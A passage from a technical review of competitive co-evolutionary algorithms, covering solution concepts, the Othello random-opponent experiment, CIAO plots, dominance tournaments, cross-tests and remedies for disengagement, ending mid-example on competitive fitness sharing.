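Benford and Lehre tested their predictions on three zero-sum games with 50-bit strategies: a simple trade-off between two players, a randomly generated generalisation of it, and a game designed to be hard for learning algorithms. Because they knew each game's equilibrium, they could make it a chosen share of each starting population of 10,000 and fill the rest at random. They ran pairwise dominance and tournament selection 25 times for each combination of γ and q, and recorded how often the share stayed above its starting level.

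For both methods and all three games, the boundary between stable and unstable settings fell between the theoretical lines for "always stable" and "never stable", and its position varied by game. Benford and Lehre take this as a sign that the gap between the lines comes from real differences between games rather than weak proofs. In some games, the equilibrium survived from very small starting shares, well outside the guaranteed range.

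The length of these runs is unclear. The text gives a budget of 400,000 payoff evaluations, which at three per selection would allow only about 13 generations of pairwise dominance. But the results caption refers to a departure time above 400,000, which under the paper's definition would be measured in generations. If the runs lasted only about 13 generations, they could reveal rapid losses but not slow ones.

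A bigger limitation is that the experimenter has to know the equilibrium in advance, and nobody knows it for a problem like the robot chase. The equilibrium also has to be strict, which excludes the games that cycle most readily. In rock-paper-scissors, the break-even strategy is an equilibrium but not a strict one, so selection doesn't favor it once the opponents play it. The thresholds also apply only to programs that store nothing. Benford and Lehre removed the archive from an earlier version of their tournament method to make it fit the theory. An archive holds exact copies that mutation doesn't change, so a search that uses one may tolerate more mutation than these figures indicate.

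### Damping the dynamics

*Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) instead stabilizes the scores themselves by adding a fixed reference opponent, called a marker. An agent's fitness is a weighted average of its score against the marker and its average score against a sample of current opponents. The marker initially gets 90% of the weight. If an agent beats the marker comfortably but does badly against the sample, the marker's weight falls towards 50%. The program replaces the marker only after the population has done well for several generations in a row.

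A controller adjusts the threshold for "doing well" during the run. It uses a rough indicator of divergence, meaning whether small disturbances to the search tend to grow or die away. Shi and colleagues don't calculate the divergence itself.

They compared the full method with the same optimiser without the marker and controller, using 30 runs per game. In rock-paper-scissors, the full method ended much closer to the equilibrium, with an error of 0.0005 against 0.088 for the plain optimiser (measured as Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match). In a version with 100 moves, the full method's error was 0.0043 and the plain optimiser's was 0.0122. With 1,000 moves, the advantage almost disappeared (0.0108 against 0.0114), and another method, which builds up a set of strategies, had a lower error of 0.0011. In two coordination games, where the players gain by agreeing,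 the plain optimiser did just as well as the full method.

It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the divergence-driven part. In a separate rock-paper-scissors experiment, Shi and colleagues used the marker with a threshold they set by hand, and the populations still settled near the equilibrium. Without the marker, they kept cycling, even with a hall of fame. The marker therefore seems to cause much of the damping, while the controller seems mainly to spare the user from setting a threshold, which in this experiment required knowing the equilibrium payoff. Shi and colleagues tested only small games with known solutions and didn't measure whether the method preserves a solution under stronger mutation or after the program has discarded an informative opponent.

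## Deciding what the search should find

The guarantees above were for keeping a Nash equilibrium, which is only one of several possible goals for a search. When different agents do well against different opponents, "the best strategy" is undefined until someone decides how to combine the results. A solution concept formally states which strategies count as solutions. De Jong points out that the concept has to be chosen before any talk of progress, since a change can be an improvement under one concept and a loss under another.

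### One table, four answers

Suppose there are four agents and two possible opponents, P and Q. Each number is an agent's score against an opponent, and the opponent gets one minus that score.

| Agent | Against P | Against Q | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the goal is the highest expected utility, meaning the best average against all possible opponents, the search should find A. This criterion picks out a single agent, and playing a random sample of opponents is enough to estimate the average. Simione and Nolfi adopted it for their robots. Its weakness is that the answer depends on how common each opponent is. A has the best average only when P makes up more than 7/16 of the opponents, and below that C does better. "All possible opponents" usually means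 all settings of the numbers that encode a strategy, so a clumsy strategy produced by millions of settings counts millions of times.

If the goal is the best worst case (also called maximin), the answer is B, which never scores below 0.4. *Bridging Supervised Learning and Test-Based Co-optimization* (Popovici, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who has to place a few shut-off valves in a network of water pipes so that as many users as possible still get water after damage. The engineer could maximise the average number of users supplied across all possible kinds of damage, or the number supplied after the worst kind. The drawback of maximin is that only each agent's worst result counts. B has the lowest average in the table, and if some opponent beat every agent completely, they would all tie at zero.

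The equilibria in the last section were strict, but a Nash equilibrium only requires that neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In this table, no equilibrium has the agents' side always playing the same agent. If it plays A, the opponents do best with Q. The best reply to Q is C, the best reply to C is P, and the best reply to P is A again. But a player can also mix strategies by choosing at random before each contest. An even mixture of A and C scores 0.55 against both P and Q, so the opponents can't exploit it. If the opponents play P 7/16 of the time, A and C both score 0.55 and the other agents score less, so the agents' side has no reason to change either. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixing is allowed. In a zero-sum game like this one, no mixture has a better worst-case score than the equilibrium mixture, which is why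 its 0.55 is higher than B's 0.4.

A strategy can be hard to exploit and still score lower than others. The mixture averages 0.55 to A's 0.6, and if every opponent played P, it would still score 0.55 while A scored 1.0. Simione and Nolfi reject the concept for this sort of reason. De Jong adds that a game can have many equilibria, some of them dominated, but he also sees an advantage for a search in that an equilibrium may need relatively few agents.

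The Pareto-optimal set contains every agent that no other agent dominates. Here that is A, B and C. D is not in the set because A does better against both opponents, even though D's average is higher than B's. This concept makes the fullest use of the results, and de Jong values it because an agent with an unusual win may be useful for developing later ones. But someone must still choose among the agents in the set, and with many opponents almost every agent is in it. If the results of two agents were unrelated, one would do better than the other against all of ten opponents in only about one in 500 comparisons. Simione and Nolfi also object that the concept suits only deterministic contests. Where luck plays a part, a single lucky result can prevent an agent from being dominated.

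The choice matters less when one agent can do as well as possible against every opponent, though most games have no such agent. For example, a sorting network that sorts every input has the best average score and the best worst-case score, and no other network dominates it.

### An answer that never gets worse

Stating a solution concept doesn't ensure that an algorithm will search for it. Sevan Ficici, whose 2004 doctoral thesis was on solution concepts in co-evolution, argued that the concept is part of the problem's definition, and that an algorithm avoids the usual pathologies only if it implements the concept. By this he meant that its successive answers must approach the solution monotonically, never getting worse by the concept's own measure. Such an algorithm might still move between equally good answers, but it couldn't lose anything that is valuable under the concept.

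Perfect memory is not enough to ensure that a search keeps improving. Ficici (2005), in *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, considered an algorithm that stores everything it discovers and periodically reports the best solution so far. He showed that whether the reports keep improving depends on the solution concept, and that the concept implemented by the conventional co-evolutionary algorithm doesn't guarantee that they will.

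In the table above, discovering more opponents can lead to a worse answer. Suppose P and Q each come in many variants that play alike, with equal numbers of both, so that A has the best true average. The search has found A, C, one variant of P and one of Q. A's total is 1.2 and C's is 1.0, so the program reports A. Then it discovers two more variants of Q. The totals are now 1.6 for A and 2.8 for C, so it reports C, whose true average is lower. This happens without any forgetting, because the new variants make the sample of opponents less representative.

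The same search has improved by another measure, the best total against the known opponents, which rose from 1.2 to 2.8. This total can never fall as long as the program deletes nothing. Anyone claiming monotonic progress therefore has to say which measure they are using.

De Jong's definition, for contests that end in a win or a loss, is about sets of opponents:

1. If a single agent can beat a given set of stored opponents, then at every later time some single agent must be able to beat that whole set.
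2. Every time the stored agents change, they must gain the ability to beat some set that no single agent could beat before.

The first condition prevents the search from getting worse, and the second prevents changes that bring no improvement. Neither makes the search fast, since a program that never accepts a new agent would meet both.

Guarantees like this usually need unlimited memory, because a limited store eventually has to discard opponents that may matter later. De Jong notes that an archive based on the Nash equilibrium can guarantee monotonic progress in symmetric games, but only if its memory is unbounded. His later algorithm for expected utility, MaxSolve, has bounded and unbounded versions, and only the unbounded one has a guarantee. Practical programs are therefore designed for a solution concept without strictly implementing it, so we can't infer from the design alone that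 the final agent is the best one the search found.

### Random opponents and the Othello experiment

If the goal is the best average score against all possible opponents, the program can draw a fresh random sample of opponents every generation, instead of co-evolving them, and score each agent against that sample. The opponents don't evolve, so there is no arms race and nothing to drive a cycle.

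In 2012, Siang Yew Chong and colleagues reported that training against random opponents produced better players of the board game Othello than co-evolution did. Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, suspected that the comparison favoured the random-opponent method. Chong and colleagues had judged the players by their average result against random players, which is what that method trains for. Plain co-evolution isn't designed for that goal, or for any other known solution concept.

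In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8 × 8 board and flip any enemy pieces that they trap in a line. The player with more pieces at the end wins. Jaśkowski and colleagues used simple players, each defined by 64 weights, one for each square. A player looks one move ahead, adds up the weights of the squares that each side would hold, and picks the move with the best total. Mutation changed every weight by up to 0.1. Random opponents had each weight drawn uniformly from −10 to 10.

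They compared five ways of choosing opponents and otherwise selected and mutated players in the same way. In the two-population versions, the second population consisted of opponents that earned fitness for distinguishing between players, with more credit for distinctions that few other opponents made. The mixed versions drew half of each player's opponents from evolving populations and half at random. They ran each method 120 times, and each run used one million games, with 5,000 in each of 200 generations.

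At the end of each run, the fittest player of the last generation played 50,000 games against random players. The 120 finalists of each method then played those of every other method in a round-robin tournament. A win earned one point and a draw half a point.

| Opponents during training | Score against random players | Score in the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Random only | 86.46% | 47.7% |
| Two populations, plus random | 86.44% | 51.3% |
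| One population, plus random | 83.63% | 54.9% |
| One population | 80.34% | 50.0% |
| Two populations | 79.97% | 46.2% |

Against random players, training on random opponents was about six points better than plain co-evolution, which confirms the earlier result. Two-population co-evolution did just as well when half of its opponents were random. In the tournament, the players trained only on random opponents came fourth of five. They lost to every group except the two-population players, and Jaśkowski and colleagues considered the gap between those two groups too small to interpret. One-population co-evolution with random opponents won clearly, scoring 56.3% of the points against the players trained only on random ones.

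To find out why the rankings differed, they devised the performance profile. They generated 500,000 random opponents and rated each one by playing it twice against each of 1,000 others, which took a billion games. They sorted the opponents into narrow bands of strength and plotted each method's average score in each band. The players trained only on random opponents scored about 90% against weak opponents rated at 40%, but their scores fell quickly as the opponents got stronger. The one-population players trained with random opponents scored lower against opponents rated below about 68%, where the two curves met.

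This fits the tournament result but doesn't quite prove the explanation. None of the 500,000 random opponents reached a rating of 80%, while the evolved players in the tournament averaged between about 80% and 86%. The profiles therefore don't include opponents as strong as those in the tournament, and Jaśkowski and colleagues had to extrapolate the trend. In *The performance profile* (2016), they presented the tool as a general way to recover information lost in averaging. It would be less useful for stronger kinds of player, because players that beat nearly every random opponent would all have nearly the same profile.

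In the study, adding random opponents improved both forms of co-evolution on both measures. This is puzzling because most of these opponents were mediocre and should have been no challenge after many generations. Jaśkowski and colleagues speculate that random opponents prevent forgetting. That would fit de Jong's example of the discarded opponent, but the experiment didn't test the idea.

A more basic limit of random opponents is that they never get better. Simione and Nolfi argue that an agent trained on them can't learn to defeat strong opponents. They cite another 2013 Othello study, by Samothrakis, Lucas and Runarsson, in which random opponents gave much poorer results than a variant of MaxSolve. The cellular automata described earlier also did far better with evolved opponents than with random ones. How well random sampling works seems to depend on whether the opponents are hard enough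 to expose the faults that matter, and for complicated strategies they often won't be.

### Matching the training and the test to the goal

Jaśkowski and colleagues decline to say which of their two measures is better. That depends on which opponents a player will meet in the real world, and usually nobody knows their distribution. Someone running a search still has to assume one, and should base both the scoring of agents in training and the testing of the result on that assumption.

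| Goal | Score during training | Final test |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | Average against a sample of the opponents the agent is meant to face | Average against a fresh sample of the same kind |
| Best worst case | Lowest score against opponents evolved to be difficult | A new search for opponents that beat the finished agent |
| Nash equilibrium | Lowest score, with mixtures allowed | How much the best reply to the finished mixture can gain |
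| Pareto-optimal set | A separate result for every opponent | Separate results against fresh opponents |

Scoring for the wrong goal can make a search fail. Hevia Fajardo and Lehre (2023), in *How Fitness Aggregation Methods Affect the Performance of Competitive CoEAs*, proved this for a game in which one side chooses a whole number x to maximise xy − αx − βy and the other chooses a whole number y to minimise it, where α and β are fixed. The equilibrium is x = β and y = α. In each generation, the program makes several mutated copies of one parent on each side, plays every copy on one side against every copy on the other, and keeps the best copy from each side.

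If the program scores each copy by its worst result, it finds the equilibrium in polynomial time (Hevia Fajardo and Lehre proved this for a version that creates the copies deterministically). If it scores by the average, it almost certainly takes time exponential in its starting distance from the equilibrium, because the average depends on x only through x × (average y − α). Whenever the opponents' average y is above α, the largest x scores highest, even if it has already overshot β. The populations circle the equilibrium and tend to drift further away with every lap. They still circle when the program scores by the worst result, but this scoring favours copies nearer the equilibrium often enough for the search to reach it. Experiments showed the same contrast in other search spaces.

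The game is very simple, and the result doesn't make averages a bad choice in general. The aim was to find an equilibrium, and the average was over the search's current opponents, which often all lay on the same side of α. An average over a representative sample of opponents would be a different score.

The final test can go wrong in the same way. A random sample of opponents is suitable for estimating an agent's average performance but poor at finding its worst case. If one opponent in 10,000 beats an agent, a test against 1,000 random opponents will miss the weakness about 90% of the time. A tournament among evolved champions reveals little about how an agent would do against beginners, and its ranking can change with the entrants. For an agent that has to face strong but unfamiliar opponents, a cross-test against champions from independent runs is a better test than either.

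Whatever the goal, the final test has to use new opponents. Popovici adds that a test set gives an unbiased estimate only once. If someone uses the final test to pick the best of several agents and then reports the winner's score, that score is biased upwards, so the reported score has to come from a different set of opponents.

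## Testing whether a run has made progress

A final test evaluates a search once, at the end. Researchers also need to know whether the search has been improving, cycling or standing still, and they can't tell from the recorded fitness. They usually save individuals during the run and later play them against opponents those individuals never faced.

### Saving the champions

The simplest record of a run is a copy of each population's champion, its best individual, from every generation. Which individual is best depends on the opponents it is scored against. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, for example, Miconi and Channon scored each creature only against the other population's current champion, so a new champion was the creature that did best against that one opponent.

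In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack (2004) object to champion-only records for this reason, and because a champion is a poor guide to the rest of its population. They propose saving every agent and averaging the results of all agents against all opponents. With 80 agents on each side, comparing two generations takes 6,400 contests instead of one. Whole populations take little space to store, though, so it makes sense to save some of them and decide later how much to replay.

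### Reading a table of champions

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced the CIAO plot, short for "current individual against ancestral opponents". Each champion plays the opposing champions of its own generation and every earlier one, and the plot shows each result as a shade of grey in a triangular grid. In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano (1998) added the later generations, which turns the triangle into a square. The resulting master tournament contains one CIAO triangle for each population.

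Here is an invented master tournament for a run with steady progress. Each number is the predator's score, and the prey's score is one minus that number.

| Predator from generation | Prey 0 | Prey 100 | Prey 200 | Prey 300 | Prey 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 300 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
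| 400 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right holds the scores from the run itself, which stay at 0.5. Each column shows how successive predators score against the same prey, so the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first column must come from the predators. Each row shows how one predator scores against successive prey. The last predator scores 0.9 against the oldest prey and 0.5 against the newest, so the prey have become harder to catch.

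Comparisons along a row are easy to confuse with comparisons down a column. Simione and Nolfi credit predators with historical progress if they score significantly better against earlier prey than against the prey of their own time. This compares scores along a row, so predators that had never changed would still pass if every row were 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5. A direct test of historical progress compares two predators against the same earlier prey. Against the prey of generations 0 to 300, the predator from generation 400 averages 0.75, compared with 0.65 for the predator from generation 300.

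The second table comes from the four-strategy game described earlier, in which A beats B, C beats A, D beats C and B beats D. The two populations take turns switching strategies.

| Predator from generation | Prey 0 (B) | Prey 100 (C) | Prey 200 (C) | Prey 300 (B) | Prey 400 (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 (D) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
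| 300 (D) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 (A) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now the last two predators both average 0.5 against the first four prey. The first column also contains a breakdown at generation 200, where the predator loses to a prey that its ancestor beat. The ability returns at generation 400. The first and last rows are identical, which suggests that the predators have rediscovered an old strategy, although different behaviours can produce the same results.

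Lines parallel to the main diagonal reveal the cycle. Every predator beats the prey from 100 generations earlier and loses to the prey from 300 generations earlier. In a larger plot of a regular cycle, such lines form alternating light and dark bands.

Miconi and Channon found clear breakdowns in their own tables. Their creatures were made of jointed blocks and competed for control of a cube. In one run, population 2's champion from about generation 110 could beat every sampled champion of population 1, including later ones. But another creature replaced it by doing better against the current opponent, and population 1 soon took the lead with creatures that the old champion would have beaten. In a second run, a new type of opponent upset the ranking within population 2. The new champion still lost to this opponent, though less badly than its rivals did, and it also lost to many others.

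A CIAO plot can show only historical progress. The master tournament adds matches against future opponents, which the agents had never met, and these results are harder to interpret. Nolfi and Pagliuca treat success against future opponents as a sign of global progress. Miconi objects that future opponents descend from the ones the agents trained on, so they aren't an independent sample. He accepts that a very large difference, such as between a champion that beats nobody and one that beats everybody, probably reflects a global improvement, but smaller differences may not.

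### What a table costs and what sampling hides

For 500 generations, a full master tournament takes 500 × 500 = 250,000 matches, and a CIAO plot for one population takes 125,250. If chance affects the results, each match needs several episodes. In 2007, Miconi reported that a run of 200,000 contests between simulated fighting creatures took more than ten days. At that speed, the full master tournament would take longer than the run.

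Miconi and Channon therefore kept only every tenth champion. Their coarse-grained table has 50 champions per side and takes 2,500 matches, or a little over three hours at the same speed. They argue it is also easier to read, since it removes small irregularities and keeps the long-term trends.

Sampling hides anything that comes and goes between two samples, including brief breakdowns. It also hides a cycle exactly as long as the sampling interval, because every sampled champion comes from the same point in the cycle and the run seems to have stopped changing. A slightly longer cycle looks much slower than it is. The regular rock-paper-scissors cycle described earlier took about 45 generations, so it would be visible with samples every 10 generations but not with samples every 45. Sampling can also create false patterns. When Cartlidge and Bullock sampled a simulation of competing bacteria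 every 50 steps, the middle of the plot showed a vertical line that wasn't in the full data.

A second table of 50 consecutive generations would take another 2,500 matches and reveal many short cycles. Alternatively, a sliding window compares each generation only with its recent neighbours. Bader-Natal and Pollack's formula gives 2bg − b² cells for a window of b generations in a run of g generations, or 47,500 cells for a window of 50 in a run of 500.

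They also reduce the stored results to one performance measure, which compares how the newest and oldest populations in the window perform against all the stored opponents. The measure takes little computation, but its result can depend on the length of the window. In the second table above, the predator from generation 400 looks the same as the one 400 generations earlier and the exact opposite of the one 200 generations earlier.

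### When a plot looks like tartan

Diagonal bands appear only if the cycle is regular. Cartlidge and Bullock tested what happens when it is irregular, using systems whose behaviour they could inspect directly. In the rock-paper-scissors studies described earlier, each individual played ten rounds against every member of the other population. The best player of each generation then played the best opponents from its own and earlier generations.

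| Set-up | What the populations did | CIAO plot |
|---|---|---|
| Players defined by three probabilities | Cycled regularly | Diagonal bands |
| Players that were small machines reacting to the last move | Cycled irregularly | Patchwork of rectangles ("tartan") |
| The same machines with selection switched off | Drifted at random | Also tartan |
| Simulated bacteria of three strains | Cycled fairly regularly within a small patch | Bands with some tartan |

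The rectangles arise because strategies last for a while and then change suddenly. Suppose both champions start playing rock at generation 50, before one switches to paper at generation 55 and the other switches to scissors at generation 60. The plot will contain a uniform rectangle of 5 by 10 generations. When strategies last for varying lengths of time, the rectangles no longer line up into diagonal bands.

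A tartan plot is therefore consistent with irregular cycling but doesn't prove it, since drift gives much the same picture. The two need different remedies, because a cycling search is still responding to its opponents while a drifting one is no longer under selection pressure. Cartlidge and Bullock tried blurring the plots and tracing the boundaries between light and dark. This made the regular bands much clearer, but the tartan plots for irregular cycling and drift remained hard to tell apart. They showed one representative run of each kind and didn't measure how often a reader would confuse them.

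An event plot worked better. It marked every generation in which the best player of population A chose paper more than 66% of the time, or the best player of population B chose rock that often. In the irregular cycle, B's rock was always followed by A's paper, although A reached paper by another route on two of eight occasions. Under drift, the events came in no particular order. The drawback is that someone has to know which behaviours to look for. For the chasing robots, suitable events might be the prey racing along the walls and the prey spinning on the spot.

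### The dominance tournament

The dominance tournament is a cheaper test that looks for a chain of champions, each able to beat all the ones before it. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004), in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*, used it for robots that gather food and then try to collide with an opponent that has less energy. Some layouts of food favour one side, so they compared two robots over 288 games, with 144 layouts played from each side. The method works as follows:

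1. The champion of the first generation is the first dominant strategy.
2. Each later champion plays the existing dominant strategies until it loses a comparison.
3. If it beats them all, it becomes the next dominant strategy.

The 13 main runs of 500 generations produced about 15 dominant strategies each. A run with 15 dominant strategies needs at most 7,500 comparisons, whereas playing all 500 champions against each other would take 124,750. On average, a robot won about 50 more of the 288 games than an opponent one level below it, and about 200 more than an opponent 15 levels below it.

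The method can't produce a loop, because a champion that loses to any dominant strategy never joins the list. But the list can't always distinguish a population that keeps cycling from one that has stopped changing. In rock-paper-scissors, it might start with rock and then add paper. Scissors beats paper but loses to rock, so the list stops at two strategies in both cases. A champion that beats everyone except one dominant strategy is also left off. The list doesn't record breakdowns either. And a strategy that beats all earlier dominant strategies may still do worse than they did against ordinary opponents.

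Stanley and Miikkulainen criticise the master tournament with an example in which A defeats 499 of 500 opponents and B defeats 498, but B beats A. Counting wins ranks A first, but they would consider B superior. If the goal is to maximise expected utility and the 500 opponents are a fair sample, A is the better choice. They also object that the master tournament doesn't show which opponents each champion defeats. This is true of a graph of total wins, but the full table of results does show which opponents each champion defeats.

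### Cross-tests against independent runs

Every test so far uses the history of one run. Estimating global progress requires opponents from outside that run, and independent runs are the most convenient source. Their champions are competent and had no influence on the agents being tested.

Miconi and Channon took 50 champions from each of the four populations in two runs and played each champion against the 150 from the other three populations. In one population, the champions from about generations 110, 280 to 300, 340 and 360 had all beaten every sampled opponent from their own run. In the wider test, those from generations 340 and 360 beat nearly all 150 opponents, but the earlier ones did much worse. Another population also had champions with perfect records within their own run, yet from about generation 100 onwards it did far worse than a population with no perfect records. The demonstration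 used only two runs, and a third of each champion's opponents still came from its own run, but the tables from single runs had clearly given the wrong ranking.

One can test for global progress by playing the sampled champions of one run against a fixed panel of opponents from other runs and plotting their average scores by generation. Miconi estimates that testing N runs with k champions each against one another takes about (kN)²/2 matches, or 125,000 for ten runs with 50 champions each. With a smaller panel, playing 50 champions from one population against the final opponents from nine other runs takes only 450 matches. Even independent runs share a program and a way of encoding strategies, so all of them may miss the same kind of opponent.

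A cross-test can also compare two methods. Nolfi and Pagliuca ran each method ten times and took one champion predator and one champion prey from every run. With F(A | O) for the score of agent A against opponent O, and superscripts for the method that produced each one, the cross-test value is

c₁₂ = (1/100) Σᵢ Σⱼ [F(Aᵢ¹ | Oⱼ²) − F(Aᵢ¹ | Oⱼ¹)], with i and j running from 1 to 10

Their printed equation has the two terms in the opposite order and doesn't divide by 100. The version here follows the note to their results table and fits the size of the values in it. They interpret a positive value as a win for method 1.

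Suppose that the predators' average scores are as follows:

| | Prey from method 1 | Prey from method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predators from method 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Predators from method 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

c₁₂ is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with predators as the agents and 0 with prey as the agents. The same predators appear on both sides of the subtraction, so the 0.2 means that method 1 produced better prey. The columns show that the two sets of predators are equally good.

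A positive value still favours method 1, because that method produced both its predators and its prey, but it is evidence about the opponents rather than the agents. Comparing the predators themselves requires subtracting down a column. Nolfi and Pagliuca's second test effectively does this, because all 40 champion predators from their four methods face the same 40 champion prey.

The 100 matches in each half of a cross-test involve only ten runs per method, so they aren't independent. Miconi dealt with this by randomly pairing 14 runs of one algorithm with 14 runs of another, which gave 14 independent comparisons.

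He also warns against pooling champions from the whole of each run. A method whose champions always beat half of all opponents could outscore one whose champions start out hopeless and end up unbeatable. He proposes an equal-effort comparison, in which champions meet only after their runs have used the same number of contests. Repeating it at regular intervals shows whether a method that starts slowly later overtakes the other.

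### Choosing a champion and a time to stop

The last champion of a run is not always the best one. In Miconi and Channon's cross-test, the two strongest individuals came from about generations 340 and 360 of a 500-generation run. Nolfi and Pagliuca chose each run's champion from the best robots of its last 40 generations. This avoids relying on a single generation, but it would have missed both of the strongest individuals in Miconi and Channon's run.

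A more thorough procedure has three steps:

1. Take saved champions from the whole run, with more from the later part.
2. Play them all against the same panel of champions from independent runs, and keep the one that does best by the chosen solution concept.
3. Measure its performance against a second panel, from runs that played no part in the choice.

The panels of opponents need to be large if the candidates are close in ability. In Nolfi and Pagliuca's test of 40 against 40, the standard deviation of the scores was about 0.4 for every method, so an average over 40 opponents has a standard error of about 0.06. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 between two agents would take roughly 1,000 opponents for each. Using the same panel for both usually reduces this number, because some opponents are hard for everyone. Adding many champions from the same few runs helps less than adding unrelated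 opponents, since close relatives tend to have the same weaknesses.

A fixed panel also helps experimenters decide when to stop a run. They can test the current champions against it at regular intervals and consider stopping when the gain over a long stretch is too small to distinguish from noise. That stretch should be longer than any earlier plateau from which the search recovered. If the champions beat nearly every opponent on the panel, their scores may have levelled off only because the panel has become too easy. Experimenters can then add stronger opponents and replay some older champions against them to give the new scores a baseline.

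To find when progress ended, Simione and Nolfi looked for each sampled generation's most recent ancestors that did significantly worse against the final opponents. In their main experiment, predators from generation 80,000 were significantly better than those from generation 30,000, but later predators, up to generation 140,000, couldn't be distinguished from any ancestors more recent than generation 30,000. Simione and Nolfi take global progress to have ended at generation 80,000 for predators and, by the same test, at generation 120,000 for prey. With only five runs, smaller gains may have gone undetected. The final opponents don't exist until the run is over, so a decision during the run requires testing against other opponents.

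A dominance tournament is less suitable as a stopping rule. Each new dominant strategy has to beat all the earlier ones, so the gaps between them tend to grow as the list gets longer, even if the search is still improving. In Stanley and Miikkulainen's runs, new dominant strategies appeared often during the first 200 generations and continued to appear, but less often, during the next 300.

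## Choosing varied opponents of useful strength

The tests in the last section can show that a search has stalled, but results against the current opponents determine which agents get copied. An opponent is useful to selection only if some agents beat it and others don't. Eighty agents form 3,160 pairs. If 40 agents beat an opponent, it separates 40 × 40 = 1,600 of those pairs. If 79 beat it, it separates only 79 pairs, and if all or none beat it, it separates none.

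Ten opponents with the same weakness would distinguish between the same pairs of candidates, so the set also has to test different abilities. *Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds Up Coevolution* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) connects each requirement to a familiar failure. Too little variety can lead to cycling, candidates may lose an ability once no opponent requires it, and opponents that are far too strong or too weak provide almost no information.

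The opponents need to differ in which agents they beat, because two opponents with very different genes may beat exactly the same ones. Anne et al. (2026) argue that the usual measures of quality and diversity don't suit adversarial problems, and they propose six new ones.

### When one side wins everything

Disengagement is the runaway lead described earlier, in which one side wins so thoroughly that scores no longer distinguish between individuals. Both populations then drift and accumulate harmful mutations. Cartlidge explains how ordinary selection can cause disengagement. Suppose most opponents beat every agent, while a few still lose to the best agents. Only those few provide any information about which agents are better, but they also have the lowest scores, so they leave the fewest offspring and may disappear within a few generations.

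In a milder form of disengagement, all agents score the same against the opponents they happened to meet but would have scored differently against others in the current population. A new sample of opponents is enough to fix this, whereas full disengagement lasts until mutation closes the gap.

Cartlidge demonstrated full disengagement in a game that an ordinary evolutionary algorithm solves easily. Each individual is a string of 100 bits, and the string with more 1s wins. He used two populations of 25, and each individual met five random opponents. Mutation favoured one population, where a mutated bit became a 1 with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the other. Without selection, individuals in the favoured population would settle at about 75 ones and those in the other at about 50.

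In a typical run, the populations disengaged and slid back towards those levels between generations 150 and 175, and again between 250 and 500. Raising the probability to 0.9 made them disengage within 50 generations and never recover. Larger populations and samples made disengagement rarer but didn't eliminate it.

### Rewarding opponents that sometimes lose

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, reduced virulence, gives the highest fitness to opponents that win often but not always. The name comes from parasites, which may spread less if they kill their hosts too quickly. The myxoma virus, for example, killed more than 99% of infected rabbits when it was introduced to Australia in 1950, but later evolved to be less deadly.

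Let x be an opponent's score divided by the best score that any opponent achieved in the same generation. With a setting λ (lambda) between 0.5 and 1, the opponent's fitness is

f(x, λ) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

This reaches its maximum of 1 when x = λ.

| Score relative to the best opponent (x) | Fitness at λ = 1 | Fitness at λ = 0.75 | Fitness at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
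| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

At λ = 1, opponents rank in the same order as under ordinary selection. At λ = 0.75, the most successful opponent is less fit than one that wins three quarters as often. At λ = 0.5, the most successful opponent has zero fitness.

Cartlidge applied this to the favoured population in the bit-string game. With λ = 0.75 from the start, the populations in his typical runs stayed engaged throughout, even with the larger advantage. But in the run with the larger advantage, introducing it after the populations had disengaged had no effect, because if every opponent wins every contest, x is 1 for all of them and they all get 0.89, so there is still nothing to select on.

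He also compared the method with the phantom parasite, an earlier remedy by Christopher Rosin. It adds an imaginary contest that an individual loses if it has won all its real contests, so a perfect record is worth no more than a record with one loss. On average over 50 runs per setting, the phantom parasite reduced disengagement compared with ordinary selection. When the advantage was large, λ = 0.75 and λ = 0.5 reduced it further.

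Holding opponents back also weakens the pressure on the agents. In the run with the smaller advantage, ordinary selection briefly brought the populations close to the maximum of 100 ones before they disengaged. With λ = 0.75, the populations were steadier but never got as high.

Another drawback is that x depends on the best opponent's score rather than on how often opponents win overall. If the best opponent wins only 40% of its contests, λ = 0.75 favours one that wins 30%, even though the opponents are already losing. The method therefore makes most sense for a side with a clear advantage. In Cartlidge's test that side was known and never changed, but in a more complicated problem the advantage may switch sides.

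### Giving more credit for rare wins

Reduced virulence controls how strong the opponents are but doesn't make them varied. Without variety, a search can overspecialise, meaning that its agents become good at exploiting a few peculiar weaknesses and poor at everything else. In 1995, Rosin and Richard Belew proposed competitive fitness sharing, which gives an agent more credit for beating an opponent that few others can beat. The fitness of agent i is

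f(i) = Σ 1/N(j), summed over every opponent j that agent i beats

where N(j) is the number of agents that beat opponent j. Here is an example with three agents and three opponents, P, Q and R:

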